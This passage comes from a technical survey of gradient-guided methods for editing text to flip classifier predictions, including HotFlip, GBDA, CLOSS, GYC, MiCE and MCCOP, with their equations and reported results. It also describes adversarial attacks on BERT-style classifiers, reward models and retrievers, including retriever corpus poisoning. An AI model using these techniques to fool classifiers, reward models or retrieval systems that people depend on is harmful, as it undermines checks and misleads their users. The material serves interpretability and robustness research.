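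The gradient is thus useful for narrowing down candidate edits but unreliable for picking the best one, so many methods use it to draw up a shortlist and then run the model on every candidate. Su and colleagues also found that the make-up of the shortlist affects an attack's success. The usual attack on retrievers picks a random position and tests the 150 most promising tokens there. Testing the five most promising tokens at each of 30 positions involves the same number of candidates, and against one retriever it raised the success rate by 15 and 17 percentage points on two datasets.

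More recently, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, tested FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial news. They shifted mixtures of tokens in the most effective direction according to a linear estimate, and used a second model to measure how far the meaning had moved. The predicted and actual changes in score agreed closely up to a distance of about 0.03, beyond which the actual change was smaller than predicted. The paraphrases they generated for the same sentences were all at a distance of about 0.25 or more, well outside the range in which the estimate was accurate.

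A linear model was still useful for ranking. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari fitted one to the paraphrases, and it separated sentences whose prediction a paraphrase could flip from those whose prediction no paraphrase could flip, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it always underestimated how far a paraphrase had to move to flip the prediction.

Shorter steps make the estimate more reliable. Partly for this reason, *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) allows a word to be replaced only by one of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, also searches only near the current token. Neighbouring words are often related in meaning, which suits an attack that has to preserve the true label. A counterfactual search doesn't have to preserve it,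 and the restriction could rule out "great" as a replacement for "dull".

Gradients can also misrepresent the classifier. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) reports that HotFlip flipped 31.7% of an ordinary sentiment classifier's predictions by changing one token. The researchers then manipulated the model so that its gradients pointed to stop words, such as "the" and "of". After that, HotFlip tried to replace all the stop words before the words that mattered, and its substitutions made no sense. A flip is still real if a forward pass confirms it, but the fact that a gradient-guided search left a word unchanged is only weak evidence that the word doesn't matter.

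### Several edits at once

Edits can interact. In the made-up review "This is not good", replacing "not" with "very" should raise the positive score, and so should replacing "good" with "bad", since "not bad" is mild praise. Making both changes gives "This is very bad", but a search that added the two estimates from the original gradient would rank this above either change alone.

HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after every edit. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, it adds up estimates from three different texts:

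$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \frac{\partial s(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial s(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial s(x_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

Here x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes. Once the review reads "This is very good", a new gradient should show that "bad" would now lower the score.

HotFlip finds sequences of edits with a beam search. At each step, it runs the model forward and backward on the b partial edits it has kept, ranks all their possible next changes and keeps the best b. Finding up to r changes takes O(br) passes in each direction, while running the model on every possible change would take O(brL|V|) forward passes for a text of length L and a vocabulary of size |V|. With b = 10, r = 5, sixty tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes instead of about 90 million forward passes.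 But if two changes help only in combination, the search may discard both at the first step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested HotFlip on a four-topic news classifier that reads text character by character, so its vocabulary is just the alphabet. The search can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a series of substitutions because the later characters of the word all move one place. With a beam of ten and a limit of 10% of the characters, HotFlip flipped the prediction for more than 90% of the texts, even when the wrong topic had to receive a confidence of at least 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps only one partial edit, did worse, especially when the required confidence was high.

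In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). The classifier builds each word's vector from its characters, so a single typo can change the vector greatly. For example, the nearest neighbours of the misspelling "loral" were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five. The edits affected people much less. Crowd workers classified unaltered items with a median accuracy of 87.49% and altered ones with 85.71%.

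Most of these edits are therefore adversarial examples. They show a developer that the classifier is sensitive to misspellings, but little about how it distinguishes world news from technology. Edits to whole words can explain more, but they are more likely to change the true label. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect a model to change its prediction when "bad" replaces "good", so their word-level attack needs constraints to exclude such swaps, which a counterfactual search can keep.

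Gradient guidance doesn't always beat a search without gradients. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared HotFlip swaps with swaps proposed by a masked language model, using the same beam search for both. They edited an irrelevant passage until a search model ranked it first, or a poor chatbot answer until a reward model, which rates such answers, preferred it to a good one. The two search models were a retriever and a reranker, which reads the query and the passage together.

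| Model | Average edits with HotFlip | Average edits with a masked language model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 | 33.9 |
| Reranker | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| Reward model | 93.8 | 48.6 |

Searches that failed within 512 steps counted as 512 edits. Using the gradient roughly halved the number of edits on the retriever but nearly doubled it on the reward model. The reward model was the largest of the three models and had a different task and different texts, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. The counts are also far too high for counterfactuals, because the edited text had to overtake a competitor, which is harder than crossing the nearest decision boundary.

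### Optimised embeddings and real words

An alternative to ranking swaps is to move the embedding itself until the prediction flips, then look up the nearest word. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the altered embedding typically matches no word. BERT has 30,522 token embeddings in a 768-dimensional space, and nothing in the objective moves the altered embedding towards any of them.

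The nearest word may then fail to flip the prediction, even if the score is linear. In the earlier example, the shortest move from "dull" that raises the score to 0.02, just past the boundary, is 1.9 times the gradient, or (1.52, −0.76). It ends at (0.52, −0.56). That point is 0.66 from "fine" and 0.73 from "great", so the search returns "fine". The score of "fine" is −0.26, so the prediction stays negative. "Great" would have flipped it, but the search selects words only by distance.

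*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proves that infinitely many embeddings share the same nearest word. Two of these embeddings can affect the model very differently, but replacing both with that word removes the difference. The nearest token may also not be a sensible word. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) reports that in GPT-2's original embeddings, a token's neighbours are often fragments that share its letters but not its meaning.

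Optimised embeddings can be far from any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised embeddings to activate single neurons in a small network as strongly as possible. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and the closest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The nearest words activated the neurons less strongly than the best phrase found by searching a collection of real captions.

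*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar et al., 2023) did the same for 924 neurons in BERT and found an average similarity of 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most. These searches started from random inputs with no penalty for distance. A counterfactual search starts from a real text and is designed to stay close to it, so its embeddings should end up closer to those of real words, but the lookup can still fail for the same reason.

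Some methods change the search to make the result easier to read. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts each move to directions that lead from the current word towards other words, so a reader can interpret the move as a partial substitution. Other methods change how vectors are converted back to text. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a second network trained to recover a document's tokens from the retriever's internal vectors, which depend on the surrounding words. The attack alters those vectors for the whole document at once, and the second network turns them back into text.

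### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxation restricts the network's input at each position to a weighted average of token embeddings. The weights are probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. If a position is 70% "dull", 10% "fine" and 20% "great", its embedding in the running example is (−0.41, 0.09). The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust them.

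Poerner and colleagues point out that the best plain mixture may spread its weight over many tokens, and the network never saw such inputs in training. Taking the most probable token at each position can then give a text that behaves quite differently from the mixture. To fix this, they used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise and pushes each mixture towards a single token. In their tests it was the only form of optimisation that beat the search through real captions, although the phrases it found were hardly English, such as "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" for a neuron that responds to food.

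Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built the GBDA attack on the same technique. They give every token j at every position i an adjustable number Θᵢⱼ, and draw a mixture as follows:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + \gamma_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + \gamma_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

The γ terms are random noise from the Gumbel distribution, chosen so that the token with the largest total is a random sample from the probabilities that Θ defines. The temperature T controls how close the mixture comes to a single token. If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the first token's weight is above 0.999. A low temperature makes the mixtures more like real text, but the gradient becomes less useful because the weights jump abruptly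 from one token to another.

The search begins at the original text, with Θ set to 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for all the others. With BERT's vocabulary, 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and 15 gives it about 99%. The optimiser then takes 100 steps to reduce the total of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde{\pi})\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x, \tilde{\pi})$$

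The first term falls to zero once the model scores a wrong class above the correct one by a set margin. The second is a language model's loss on the text, which penalises poor fluency. The third uses BERTScore to penalise changes of meaning. BERTScore matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text by comparing a language model's representations of the tokens in context.

Low loss on mixtures does not guarantee that a text made of single tokens will flip the prediction. Guo and colleagues therefore draw up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and run the model on each until one flips the prediction. This cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews. Each text took about 20 seconds.

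In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the search with the fluency penalty replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and one mention of "Turkey" with "Barcelona", and the prediction changed from "World" to "Business". Without the penalty, the search produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Counterfactuals must also be fluent, so a search for them would keep the penalty.

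A counterfactual search would drop the third term, the penalty on changed meaning, because it is meant to preserve the true label and works against edits such as "dull" to "great". But that term also keeps the new text close to the original, so the search would need another penalty to do this. One simple choice is the expected number of changed tokens, which is the sum over positions of one minus the original token's probability.

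Even with the penalty on changes in meaning, some of the attack's outputs look like counterfactuals with correct new predictions. In one example, the model judges how a sentence about water quality relates to the claim "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water." The sentence says concentrations should not exceed official limits, so the claim contradicts it. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the prediction became "entailment", meaning that the claim follows from the sentence. Many readers would agree with the new prediction. If they are right, the edit changed the true label, which the attack was supposed to preserve.

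GBDA can only substitute tokens, since each position has to hold exactly one. So it cannot insert "not", which is often the smallest edit that reverses a sentence's meaning.

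## How are edits found by optimising a text's internal representation?

An optimised embedding seldom matches a real word, and the word nearest to it may not flip the prediction. Pope and Fern's method, CLOSS, keeps the optimisation but replaces the nearest-word lookup with a language model, which takes the optimised embeddings and proposes several words for each position. CLOSS then runs the classifier on combinations of these words and searches for a small set that flips the prediction. The name stands for "Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-guided Search", where "latent" refers to the vectors inside the network.

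### Proposing candidate words

CLOSS starts from the embeddings of the original text and adjusts them to minimise:

$$\min_{E'} \; \text{CE}\big(M(E'), y'\big) + \sum_{j} |e'_j - e_j|$$

M(E′) is the classifier's output for the adjusted embeddings E′, and y′ is the target class. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute changes to the numbers in the embeddings.

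For example, raising the target probability from 0.10 to 0.70 lowers the cross-entropy from 2.30 to 0.36, so the change reduces the total loss if the numbers move by less than about 1.9 in total. A squared penalty would be almost zero for tiny shifts, so the optimiser would shift every word a little. The L1 penalty increases by the same amount for every unit of change, which discourages changes to words that contribute little to the flip.

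The optimiser takes K steps, 30 by default, and CLOSS uses the embeddings from every step. This makes the result less sensitive to the stopping point and gives more varied candidates.

CLOSS passes each set of embeddings through the classifier's encoder, the part of BERT or RoBERTa that computes a vector for each position from the whole text. A language-modelling head, the layer that originally let BERT predict hidden words, then turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. But training BERT as a classifier changes the encoder's vectors, so the original head no longer fits them. Pope and Fern therefore retrain the head on the 1,000 texts they want to explain, which takes little time.

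At each step, CLOSS adds one candidate per position, choosing the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already on the list. After 30 steps, every position has 30 candidates. In "A dull film", the first step might add "boring" as a replacement for "dull", because the embeddings have barely changed. A later step might add "great", because the embeddings then favour a positive prediction. Unlike a nearest-word lookup, the encoder takes the neighbouring words into account.

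The optimised embeddings may still not correspond to any possible text. This matters less in CLOSS, which uses them only to find candidate words and runs the classifier on every candidate edit as a sequence of real tokens.

### Scoring substitutions in combination

A sixty-token review now has 1,800 candidate substitutions. CLOSS first discards most positions, using a saliency score:

$$\text{saliency}(i) = \big|\nabla_{e_i}\hat{y} \odot e_i\big|^2$$

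The formula multiplies the gradient of the classifier's score ŷ by the token's embedding, number by number, then squares the products and adds them up. CLOSS keeps only as many of the highest-scoring positions as the edit may change. With a cap of 15%, it keeps nine positions and 270 substitutions for the sixty-token review.

Edits interact, so a substitution's effect on its own doesn't reliably predict its effect alongside others. Pope and Fern handle this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a team's gains among its members. In his setting, players form coalitions, each with a value. In CLOSS, the players are substitutions, and a coalition L is a set of substitutions made at the same time. Its value V(L) is how far they move the classifier's score towards the target class.

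A player's Shapley value is a weighted average of what coalitions gain when that player joins. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, give the standard formula, which for a substitution s among N substitutions reads:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{L \,\not\ni\, s} \frac{1}{N\binom{N-1}{|L|}}\Big[V(L \cup \{s\}) - V(L)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every coalition without s, which is impossible to compute for 270 substitutions. Pope and Fern simplify it by considering only coalitions of one size c and giving all others a value of zero. V(L ∪ {s}) then contributes only when L has c − 1 members, and V(L) only when L has c members:

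$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{c-1}}\sum_{\substack{|L|=c \\ s \in L}} V(L) \;-\; \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{c}}\sum_{\substack{|L|=c \\ s \notin L}} V(L)\right]$$

Exactly $\binom{N-1}{c-1}$ coalitions of size c contain s, and $\binom{N-1}{c}$ do not. Dividing each sum by its coefficient therefore gives a mean:

$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\text{mean } V \text{ with } s \;-\; \text{mean } V \text{ without } s\Big]$$

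The factor 1/N is the same for every substitution and doesn't affect the ranking, so Pope and Fern leave it out.

This count assumes that any c substitutions can be combined, but CLOSS never combines two replacements for the same word, since they can't both be applied. Every position has the same number of candidates, so this restriction rules out the same fraction of coalitions with s as without s. If the impossible coalitions have a value of zero, only the constant factor changes.

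Suppose A, B and C are substitutions at three different positions, and CLOSS tests them in pairs. The pairs have the values V(AB) = 0.6, V(AC) = 0.2 and V(BC) = 0.1.

| Substitution | Mean of the pairs with it | Value of the pair without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 |

The search would favour A, then B. C's score is negative because the two pairs that contain it move the prediction towards the target, but by less than the pair AB does. It doesn't mean that C pushes the prediction the wrong way. The three differences add up to zero, as they always do when no substitutions conflict, so they only rank the substitutions against each other.

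Even with one coalition size, there are far too many coalitions to test, so CLOSS draws them at random. It sets the coalition size to half the number of positions it kept, and aims to test each substitution w times on average. With n tokens and a cap of C_max, there are C_max·n·K substitutions, and each coalition tests half of C_max·n of them at once. The number of coalitions needed is:

$$\frac{w \cdot C_{\max}\, n\, K}{0.5 \cdot C_{\max}\, n} = 2wK$$

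With the default w = 5 and K = 30, this takes 300 runs of the classifier, however long the text is. For example, a forty-token review has six positions and 180 substitutions, which are tested in coalitions of three, so it needs 5 × 180 / 3 = 300 runs. An eighty-token review has twice as many substitutions, but each coalition also tests twice as many.

The count of w covers only the mean with s. Each coalition also contributes to the mean without s for every substitution s it leaves out, so one run of the classifier improves the estimates for all the substitutions. Kolpaczki and colleagues later built a general method on this idea, for coalitions of every size. They proved that its error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of players, while the bound for an older method, which samples one player's contribution at a time, grows in proportion to that number.

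CLOSS then runs a beam search of width b = 15. It extends each partial edit with the 15 substitutions that have the best Shapley values and don't clash with the ones already made. It runs the classifier on every resulting text, ranks the texts by the target score minus the fraction of tokens changed, and keeps the best 15. The search stops at the first flip or when it reaches the cap. Trying one-word edits before two-word edits tends to keep the final edit small, but the search can miss a smaller edit that was never in the beam.

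### Results against HotFlip

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 IMDB film reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, a task in which the classifier judges whether a passage answers a question. For each task, they used every method to explain a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier, and let it change at most 15% of the tokens.

HotFlip, which ranks substitutions by their gradients, was the white-box method in the comparison. With RoBERTa and its developers' suggested settings, it failed on 37.0% of the reviews. Those settings were meant for single-character edits, which offer far fewer choices than word edits, so Pope and Fern widened the beam from 10 to 100. They also required edits branching from the same partial edit to change different positions, which stops the beam from filling up with replacements for the same word.

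| Data and classifier | Method | Failure rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RoBERTa | CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 | 558 |
| | Tuned HotFlip | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 | 305 |
| IMDB, BERT | CLOSS | 4.1% | 2.8% | 98.9 | 537 |
| | Tuned HotFlip | 4.5% | 4.2% | 129 | 234 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | CLOSS | 5.1% | 3.3% | 92.4 | 455 |
| | Tuned HotFlip | 3.4% | 4.0% | 125 | 90 |
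| QNLI, BERT | CLOSS | 3.5% | 3.3% | 143 | 424 |
| | Tuned HotFlip | 2.1% | 3.8% | 178 | 71 |

In all four cases, CLOSS changed fewer tokens than HotFlip and produced text with lower perplexity. The lower perplexity is unsurprising, because CLOSS only uses words proposed by a language model, while HotFlip doesn't account for fluency. On IMDB, CLOSS failed clearly less often with RoBERTa, but with BERT the failure rates differed by only about four reviews in a thousand. On QNLI, HotFlip failed less often.

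CLOSS also used more queries, from nearly twice as many on IMDB with RoBERTa to six times as many on QNLI with BERT. By the formula above, it uses about 300 of them to estimate Shapley values. The extra queries add little time for a developer with a local copy of the classifier, since Pope and Fern report that CLOSS usually takes seconds per text.

McAleese and Keane later found a larger gap between CLOSS and HotFlip. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, CLOSS flipped 96% of the predictions and HotFlip 63%, although HotFlip kept more of the original wording. On QNLI, CLOSS flipped 99% and HotFlip 88%, which reverses Pope and Fern's ranking. The most likely reason is that McAleese and Keane ran HotFlip with a beam width of 15 instead of 100. They also raised the cap to 30% of the tokens. Their version of CLOSS leaves out the embedding optimisation, so its good results are evidence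 that the rest of the method works.

In *TIGTEC*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) ran CLOSS on Pope and Fern's 1,000 reviews with a different classifier, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. CLOSS succeeded on 97.3% of the reviews and changed 2.3% of the tokens. Their own method, TIGTEC, masks the words that the classifier attends to most and fills the gaps with a masked language model, without optimising any embeddings. TIGTEC succeeded on 98.2% of the reviews and changed 4.2% of the tokens. Its edits raised perplexity by 25% on average, compared with 47% for CLOSS.

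Some of these settings favoured TIGTEC and others favoured CLOSS. Bhan and colleagues scored the best of three TIGTEC edits per review but only one from CLOSS, and they had tuned TIGTEC on IMDB. But TIGTEC's edits had to raise the target class's probability to at least 0.65, while CLOSS stops as soon as the prediction flips, which helps explain why CLOSS made smaller edits.

Pope and Fern also asked people to judge the grammar of the edited reviews. They chose 100 IMDB reviews of up to 50 tokens whose classification CLOSS, the tuned HotFlip and BERT-Attack had all flipped within the 15% cap. BERT-Attack, which they ran without its semantic constraints, takes its replacement words from BERT and does not use the classifier's gradients. Eight people each ranked the three edited versions of 25 reviews, with ties allowed, so two people judged each review. The two judges agreed on 75.4% of the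 pairwise comparisons.

The average ranks for grammar, where lower is better, were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. CLOSS was significantly better than HotFlip (p < 0.0001), but Pope and Fern report no significant advantage over BERT-Attack. White-box optimisation therefore brought little visible gain in grammar over a language model alone. The ranking excluded every review on which any of the methods failed, and it didn't measure whether the edits helped anyone understand the classifier.

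### What each part of CLOSS contributes

To find out which parts matter, Pope and Fern removed them one at a time. The table gives the failure rates.

| Version | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Without Shapley values | 9.4% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Without optimisation | 7.3% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Without retraining the head | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.7% |

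Removing the Shapley values made every measure worse. On IMDB with RoBERTa, the share of tokens changed rose from 3.1% to 5.7%, and perplexity rose from 72.4 to 84.5. A wider beam didn't make up for the loss. When Pope and Fern tried widths from 5 to 20 on IMDB with BERT, the version without Shapley values failed more often even when it used more queries. On longer reviews, where the search has more to explore, using more queries to estimate the Shapley values accurately reduced the total number of queries, because the beam search finished sooner.

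This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from testing substitutions in combination. The version without Shapley values chooses substitutions by saliency, which gives all 30 candidates at a position the same score, so it has almost no information about which word to insert. A stronger test would score each substitution alone, either with a gradient estimate or by running the classifier. For a sixty-token review, the second option would take 270 classifier runs, slightly fewer than the 300 that CLOSS uses to test combinations.

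Removing the optimisation raised the failure rate but made the edits more fluent. With RoBERTa, perplexity fell from 72.4 to 63.3 on IMDB and from 92.4 to 72.2 on QNLI. According to Pope and Fern, optimised embeddings are more likely to yield words that flip the prediction, but they can also fall outside the range the language model was trained on. They recommend the version without optimisation when natural wording matters most.

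That version also lacks full CLOSS's retrained head, because it takes its candidates from the original pre-trained language model. The version with optimisation but no retraining failed less often than the version without optimisation in three of the four cases, but by no more than 1.8 percentage points, and it failed more often on QNLI with RoBERTa. Optimisation thus seems to help mainly when the head has been adapted to the classifier. Pope and Fern did not test a retrained head without optimisation, so some of the improvement may come from the retraining alone.

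Pope and Fern also investigated the remaining failures by giving CLOSS much more computing time. On IMDB with RoBERTa, the failure rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9% when they widened the beam from 15 to 100, to 2.1% when they tested each substitution 50 times instead of 5, and to 0.4% when they raised the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300. When they kept every position and increased the number of Shapley samples to match, the failure rate fell below 1% on both tasks with both classifiers. Nearly every text therefore had a counterfactual within the 15% cap, so a failure at CLOSS's default settings is weak evidence that the prediction is robust.

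Like GBDA, CLOSS can only substitute tokens, so it sometimes overwrites a phrase with a non-word instead of deleting it. It also needs white-box access and a classifier built on a pre-trained language model, because it uses that model's language-modelling head to turn the classifier's vectors back into words. Pope and Fern expect the method to extend easily to more than two classes, but they tested it only on tasks with two.

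### Steering a text generator

A method that writes a new text can add and remove words freely. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method, GYC, which also optimises internal vectors, but inside GPT-2, the language model that writes the text. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, choosing each one using vectors it has stored at every layer for the tokens so far. GYC adds an adjustable change to these stored vectors without changing GPT-2's weights.

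The optimisation has two stages. GYC first adjusts the vectors until GPT-2 reproduces the original text. Madaan and colleagues found that training on the whole sentence at once got stuck, so GYC learns the words from left to right and goes back if it loses an earlier one. It then changes the vectors further to maximise a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_p \log p(x) + \lambda_c\, \text{score}(y) + \lambda_H\, H(y)$$

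The first term rewards a high probability of the original text x, which keeps the output close to it. The second rewards new texts y that meet a chosen condition, such as positive sentiment. The entropy, H, rewards variety, so that GYC can produce several different counterfactuals. Once GPT-2 can reproduce the original, GYC reduces the weight of the first term from 1 to 0.02 to avoid writing the same sentence again.

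GYC changed "I am very disappointed with the service" to "I am very pleased to get a good service", which CLOSS could not do because the length changes. Freedom to change the length can also lose the point of the original, as when GYC turned "I have a great experience here" into "I have this dish", which does not mention the experience.

On Yelp reviews of up to 15 words, 70.3% of GYC's outputs changed class. The figure was 72.1% on DBpedia, which has 14 classes of encyclopedia entry, and 42.8% on news topics. On Yelp, the outputs had an average sentence-embedding similarity of 0.61 to the original text. Replacing one random word with BERT's suggestion gave a similarity of 0.83 but changed the class only 10.9% of the time.

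A simple classifier guided the generation, but a different one, built on the language model XLNet, determined whether the class had changed, so these figures are not flip rates in the usual sense. They measure how well GYC changes sentiment or topic in general, and are weaker evidence of what one particular classifier relies on. GYC also has no penalty on the number of words changed, so its edits may include changes that weren't needed to flip the class.

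GYC can work with a classifier whose gradients are unavailable, such as one that accepts only finished text. It samples several texts, gets the classifier's score for each and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, using a reinforcement learning technique called REINFORCE. It still needs white-box access to GPT-2, which anyone can download. GYC's main practical drawback is its first stage, which Madaan and colleagues describe as computationally demanding for long sentences.

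A follow-up, *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022), steers BART instead. BART reads a text and reconstructs it, so its output stays close to the original even before steering.

More recent steering methods are designed to make smaller, more targeted changes to a generator's vectors. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) edits queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each query into a few active features, and gradient steps adjust those features until they resemble the average for a desired kind of output. At the same steering strength, changing queries disturbed the model's next-word predictions less than changing the residual stream, the main vector passed from layer to layer. The method isn't a counterfactual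 search, because nothing in its objective keeps the new text close to an original.

### From edited vectors back to sequences

*MUtE* (2026) changes the gender expressed in a finished short biography by editing a single embedding of the whole text, then turning the result back into words with a separate network. The simpler linear edits it compares against scored well on word overlap because they changed too little, mostly returning the original text.

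Kłos, Bender and Kades (2026), in *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization*, met the same problem with proteins. A protein is a sequence of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types, so it resembles a text with a very small vocabulary. They look for the fewest changes to the sequence that switch a predictor's output, for example from "unstable" to "stable". Plain gradient descent on the protein's internal representation flipped every prediction, but every result decoded to the original sequence, so the changes had affected the predictor without altering the protein.

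CLOSS avoids this outcome by leaving the original token out of its candidates and testing only real sequences. MCCOP, a method by Kłos and colleagues, instead constrains the optimisation. At each step, it changes only the five positions with the largest gradients and resets the rest to their original values. It then moves the result towards plausible proteins by blending in a cleaned-up version from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from representations of real proteins. The search stops when the predictor assigns the target class a probability of at least 95% and the decoded sequence has changed.

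| Task | MCCOP: success rate | MCCOP: changes | Genetic algorithm: success rate | Genetic algorithm: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 100% | 2.3 | 55% | 7.8 |
| Enzyme activity | 100% | 2.5 | 17% | 6.2 |
| Fluorescence | 19% | 1.4 | 36% | 5.4 |

The low success rate on fluorescence may be due to the limit of five positions, since a protein glows only if several parts fit together precisely. In 38 cases across the three tasks, MCCOP produced a sequence that was already in the data with the opposite label. This is better evidence of plausibility than a fluency score, because laboratory measurements had confirmed the label.

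The comparison is less informative about gradients in general. Both baselines propose changes at random. One is the genetic algorithm, and the other tries one change at a time and stops after 50. An average protein in the stability data has 45 amino acids and 855 possible single changes, so 50 attempts cover less than 6% of them. Kłos and colleagues did not test a search like HotFlip's, which would use the gradient to choose among real sequences.

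MCCOP also depends on a smooth predictor. Kłos and colleagues trained theirs to have small gradients and to ignore changes to the representation that leave the decoded sequence the same. Without this training, many more of the results decoded to the original sequence. But the training is a problem for explaining an existing classifier, because it changes the classifier. On the enzyme data, it raised the predictor's AUC from 0.82 to 0.93, so a counterfactual for the smoothed predictor may not hold for the original one. CLOSS retrains only the language-modelling head and leaves the classifier unchanged.

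## How are edits made by masking and rewriting words?

MiCE (Ross et al.) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to change. It masks those words, and a second network, the editor, fills the gaps with new text meant to suit the target class. CLOSS instead uses the gradients both to choose the words and to propose replacements.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a large family of methods that first identify the words to change and then generate replacements. Some choose words by their frequency in texts of each class or by their grammatical role. MiCE chooses them by their effect on the classifier.

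### Training the editor

MiCE's editor is T5, a language model trained to restore missing stretches of text. T5 can fill a gap with more or fewer words than were removed, so MiCE can insert and delete words as well as replace them.

T5 first has to learn what kind of text goes with each class. MiCE takes texts from the classifier's training data and computes a gradient norm for every token i:

$$\text{norm}(i) = \sum_{k} \left|\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial e_{i,k}}\right|$$

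Here s_y is the classifier's score for the text's label y, and e_{i,k} is the k-th number in the token's embedding. If the gradient at "dull" is (0.8, −0.4), as in the HotFlip example, the norm is 1.2. MiCE hides the 20% to 55% of tokens with the highest norms and merges neighbouring hidden tokens into one gap. It then puts the label in front of the text and trains T5 to restore the missing words.

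For example, T5 might receive the label "negative" with "A ___ film from start to finish", where the correct answer is "dull". After many such examples, T5 associates "negative" with the words that tend to fill these gaps in negative reviews. The labels can be the true ones or the classifier's own predictions, which require no labelled data.

### Searching for an edit

To edit a text, MiCE again masks the words with the highest gradient norms, but now puts the target class in front of the text. T5 fills the gaps as it would for a text of that class. In the experiments, the target was the class with the second-highest probability under the classifier.

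Hiding too few words may leave the prediction unchanged, and hiding too many makes the edit larger than necessary. MiCE uses a binary search between 0% and 55% to find a suitable share of words to hide. It starts at 27.5% and has T5 write 15 versions. If one of them flips the prediction, MiCE tries 13.75% next; if none does, it tries 41.25%. A round consists of four such steps. If a round produces no flip, MiCE keeps the three versions with the highest target probability and starts another round from each of them, up to three rounds in total.

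One of Ross and colleagues' examples comes from a multiple-choice reading test. The passage contains a letter to a woman called Ann, and the question asks how she and her children will get to Linda's home. The model chose "by train", and the edit is meant to change its answer to "on foot". The letter's writer promises to meet Ann "at the train station" and adds that "our town is small".

T5 receives the question, the target answer, the other answer options and the letter with its gaps. It replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot", and "town" with "house". Given the new letter, the model predicts "on foot".

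The edit replaces three words with four, which CLOSS could not do. Changing "town" to "house" may have been unnecessary, since neither word describes how anyone travels. MiCE does not check whether part of an edit would have been enough, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that its edits are not minimal in this strict sense.

Only the gradient norms, which determine which words are masked, require white-box access. T5 writes the replacements without any information from inside the classifier. Ranking the versions and detecting a flip require only the classifier's output probabilities, which many black-box systems also provide.

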